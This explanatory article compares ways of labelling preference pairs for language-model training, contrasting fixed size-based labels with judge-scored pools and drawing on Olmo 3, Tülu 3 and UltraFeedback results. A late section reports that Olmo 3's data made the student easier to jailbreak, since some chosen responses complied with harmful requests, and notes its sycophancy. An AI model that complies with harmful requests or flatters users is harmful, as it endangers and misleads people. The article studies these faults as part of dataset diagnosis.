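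SmolLM3's scores improved in mathematics, science, coding, chat and several other areas but fell on tests with very long inputs. Hugging Face traced the fall to an earlier stage of reasoning training and noted that the preference data stopped at 24,000 tokens. The developers recovered the lost performance by averaging the model's weights with those of an earlier checkpoint in a ratio of nine to one. SmolLM3 shows that labelling by size is practical, but the developers did not compare the size-labelled reasoning pairs with judged ones, so it does not show that the labels are as good as a judge's.

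### Judging responses from a large pool

UltraFeedback is the best-known dataset that relies on a judge. Its developers drew four models at random from a set of 17 for each prompt, according to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025). GPT-4 then scored every response for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. This produced 255,864 scored responses to about 64,000 prompts, and *UltraFeedback* (2023) adds that each response came with a written critique.

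The Tülu 3 pipeline follows the same plan with 22 models and GPT-4o as the judge. According to Geng and Lambert (2026) in *Research in the Wild*, the best response becomes the chosen one and a lower-scoring response becomes the rejected one. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses 30 models from 12 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

A judge can pick a weak model's response when it is better, but strong models still write most of the chosen responses. If GPT-4, ChatGPT and InstructGPT all answered every prompt, GPT-4 would lose to ChatGPT on 16.5% of prompts and to InstructGPT on 4.7%, based on the AlpacaEval win rates. Even if those losses never overlapped, GPT-4 would write the best response to 78.8% of prompts. A pool of closely matched models would spread the wins more evenly. But if the strong models share a habit, that habit will still predict the label.

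*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) tested how much the strength of the models generating responses matters when a judge labels them. The researchers sorted UltraFeedback's models into top, middle and bottom groups by average score and built a 10,000-prompt dataset from each. They concluded that GPT-4's choices between responses mattered more than the strength of the models that wrote them. Models within each group are of similar strength, so knowing which one wrote a response is less useful for predicting its quality, and the judge's assessment matters more.

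### How often is the chosen response better?

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) audited five public preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 data, in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. They scored both responses in every pair with an independent reward model built on Llama 3 8B. The reward model agreed with the label in only 70% to 80% of pairs in four of the datasets. Agreement was higher in the fifth, a dataset of programming answers, where faults such as syntax errors are easier to spot.

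The reward model makes mistakes too, so a disagreement doesn't prove that the label is wrong. GPT-4o disagreed with Geng and colleagues' size labels about as often (19.5%). This comparison is loose because the pairs and the judges differ, but it gives no reason to assume that judged labels from a large pool are much cleaner than size labels from two well-chosen models.

Djuhera and colleagues then built a new dataset, UltraMix, from the pairs with clear prompts that were not too easy. The reward model also had to agree with the label and give the chosen response a fairly high score. UltraMix has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than the Tülu 3 data, yet all eight students they trained scored higher with it, by 1.1 to 2.5 points on average across 14 benchmarks.

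The improvement came from the mix of subjects as well as from removing badly ordered pairs. A first version with 170,000 pairs barely beat the Tülu 3 data on a Llama student (54.2 against 54.0) and did worse on programming and instruction following. The score rose to 56.0 only after the researchers added 20,000 pairs, mostly mathematics and programming.

### Olmo 3's reasoning data

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) built one preference dataset for a reasoning model and another for a model that answers directly. The reasoning dataset used 200,000 prompts and size labels alone, with the same two Qwen3 models as SmolLM3. A judge would have needed responses from a varied pool of models that show their reasoning, and few open models did.

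| Model | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, chosen | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, rejected | 35.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 |
| After more SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

Imitating the chosen model made the student worse, even though the chosen model was much stronger. The researchers suggest that the student had already trained on better examples of reasoning. DPO's gains were mostly in mathematics and programming. The AIME 2025 score rose from 58.8 to 66.3, while instruction following on IFEval fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

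In a separate comparison, the benefit remained after reinforcement learning. The model that started from DPO scored 74.1 and the one that started from SFT scored 71.9, although each figure comes from a single run.

### Why better generators did not help

For the model that answers directly, Ettinger and colleagues first tried to update the judged data from OLMo 2 by bringing in newer generators and replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table shows four individual benchmark scores and the average over all nine benchmarks. BigBenchHard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

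| Preference data | Average | BigBenchHard | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| Judged, newer generators and judge | 55.4 | 51.2 | 72.2 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| The same, with weak models always in the pool | 56.3 | 50.4 | 71.6 | 81.9 | 44.4 |
| The same, with the worst response rejected | 57.4 | 53.6 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 47.0 |
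| Size labels only | 57.6 | 49.5 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 46.1 |
| Size labels and judged pairs | 60.4 | 66.9 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 49.8 |

The newer generators and judge did not change the average. They raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 12.3 points but lowered the scores on BigBenchHard and IFEval. The researchers suspect that nearly all the new generators were so capable that the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed.

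They responded by making the rejected responses worse. First they made sure weaker models answered every prompt, which added 0.9 points. Then they always rejected the lowest-scoring response instead of any lower-scoring one, which added another 1.1. These changes make the judged pairs more like source-labelled ones, because weak models now probably write most of the rejected responses. A good answer from a weak model can still avoid rejection if the judge scores it highly.

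### Combining the two kinds of pairs

Size labels alone did as well on average as the best judged pairs. They were 6.5 points better on MATH but 3.7 points worse on IFEval, where the student ended below its starting score. The combined data kept the mathematics gain and nearly restored instruction following.

Much of the combined data's lead comes from one benchmark. The BigBenchHard score rose to 66.9, more than 13 points above the result with either kind of pair alone. Without that benchmark, the lead over size labels shrinks from 2.8 points to 1.0. The researchers don't give the number of pairs in each run alongside these scores, so a larger dataset may also have helped.

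The final dataset has 259,922 pairs. About 125,000 are labelled by model size, using the two Qwen3 models, and about 125,000 are labelled by a judge. The remaining 10,000 or so are multi-turn conversations in which only the last reply differs. These are also labelled by which model wrote the reply, with Qwen3-32B preferred over Qwen3-0.6B or GPT-4o over GPT-3.5, so slightly more than half of all pairs are labelled by source.

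Using more of the data did not always help. With size-labelled pairs, scores on AlpacaEval and on a set of logic puzzles stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME 2024 scores kept rising. Adding more programming prompts lowered programming scores. The researchers therefore tried several dataset sizes and kept the one that gave the best balance.

### Shorter answers, then better reinforcement learning

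The chosen responses tended to be longer in both halves of the data. In a fifth of the judged pairs, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one, and in a fifth of the size-labelled pairs it was at least 564 tokens longer, so using a judge did little to reduce the most extreme differences. Ettinger and colleagues filtered the chat and multi-turn pairs so that the two responses differed in length by no more than 100 tokens.

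The filter made the student's answers much shorter and lowered its scores on math tests such as MATH and AIME, where longer reasoning helps. The researchers kept the filter because they nearly always preferred the shorter answers when they tried the models themselves.

After reinforcement learning, the model with length control performed better. The researchers explain that reinforcement learning limited the 7-billion-parameter model's responses to about 8,000 tokens, and a concise model can fit more useful work into that space. Training was also steadier. They give no scores for a version without the filter, so the size of the benefit is unclear. With the full recipe, the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH score rose from 65.1 after SFT to 79.6 after DPO and 87.3 after reinforcement learning.

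### Faults that reached the student

The generators also passed on unwanted habits. Geng and Lambert recall development models that introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Other models did better on hallucination tests but seemed to make more things up in conversation, which Geng and Lambert attribute to length bias.

Training on the Olmo 3 preference data also made the student easier to jailbreak than it had been after SFT. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) found this in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, where they used features inside a language model to look for concepts that separate chosen from rejected responses. According to Ai2 (2026), which developed Olmo 3, the researchers traced part of the problem to individual pairs in which the chosen response encouraged compliance with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. Some of the requests that the student became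 more willing to answer asked for dangerous instructions as part of a story.

A size label can easily produce such a pair. If Qwen3-32B writes the scene and Qwen3-0.6B declines, the script marks the harmful answer as chosen. A judge that gives helpfulness too much weight could make the same mistake. These faults are easier to repair than Olmo 3's sycophancy, which researchers could not remove by deleting pairs.

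### The three methods side by side

| | Fixed order | Judge over a pool | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost beyond generating responses | None | About four cents a prompt for Tülu 3 | Judge fees for about half the pairs |
| Number of generators | Two or three | 17 to 30 | Two for one half and 23 for the other, in Olmo 3 |
| What the label depends on | Which model wrote each response | The text of the responses | Authorship in one half, text in the other |
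| Main failure | Rewards the chosen model's habits | Judge's errors, and too little contrast when every generator is strong | Can inherit the faults of both methods |

### Checking 500 pairs before training

A developer can look for these failures in a random sample of 500 pairs. Suppose each pair contains one response from a large model and one from a small model, and the preference labels are based on model size. The results below are invented, but the calculations work for any dataset.

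The first measurement is the reversal rate, the share of decided pairs on which a judge disagrees with the label. The judge reads each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and a pair counts as a tie if the two verdicts conflict. For 500 pairs, that takes 1,000 comparisons, which cost less than $10 at Lambert's estimate. If the judge agrees with the label on 328 pairs, disagrees on 82 and ties on 90, the reversal rate is 82/410, or 20%, with a margin of error of about four points.

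The judge's own mistakes inflate this figure. If the true reversal rate is $r$ and the judge is wrong on a share $e$ of the decided pairs, whichever response is better, the observed rate is

$$r(1-e) + (1-r)e$$

With $e = 10\%$, an observed rate of 20% means a true rate of 12.5%. The developer can estimate $e$ roughly by reading some of the pairs.

Next comes length. Say the chosen response is longer in 400 of the 500 pairs, or 80%. Better answers may simply need more words, and the reversed pairs help to test this:

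| Judge's verdict | Pairs | Chosen response is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the label | 328 | 266 (81%) |
| Disagrees | 82 | 66 (80%) |
| Tie | 90 | 68 (76%) |

The large model writes more whether its answer is better or worse. If length followed quality, the rejected response would usually be longer in the reversed pairs, where it is the better one. A student trained on these pairs would also learn to write more.

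The last measurement is how well style in general predicts which response was chosen. Much as in Curci and colleagues' test, a logistic regression classifier makes the prediction from differences in about ten surface features, such as headings and bold phrases, but here the features include word count. The script shuffles which response comes first, trains the classifier on 400 pairs and tests it on the other 100. It does this five times, with a different 100 test pairs each time, so that each pair is tested once.

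Suppose the classifier is right on 425 pairs, or 85%. Predicting the label from quality instead, by picking the response the judge prefers and guessing on ties, would be right on 328 pairs plus half of 90, or 75%. Correcting for the judge's mistakes raises this only to 81%. Style therefore predicts these labels better than quality does, and a student can lower its loss by copying the large model's formatting.

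None of these numbers has an established cut-off, but the developer can also use the sample to test a remedy. Using the judge's verdicts as labels and dropping the ties would leave 410 pairs. The chosen response would be longer in 282 of them (69%), including 266 that kept their label and 16 that switched, so the judge would remove only part of the length bias. To reduce it further, the developer could filter by length, as Olmo 3 did, or add generators whose responses appear on both the chosen and rejected sides, then repeat the check on a new sample.
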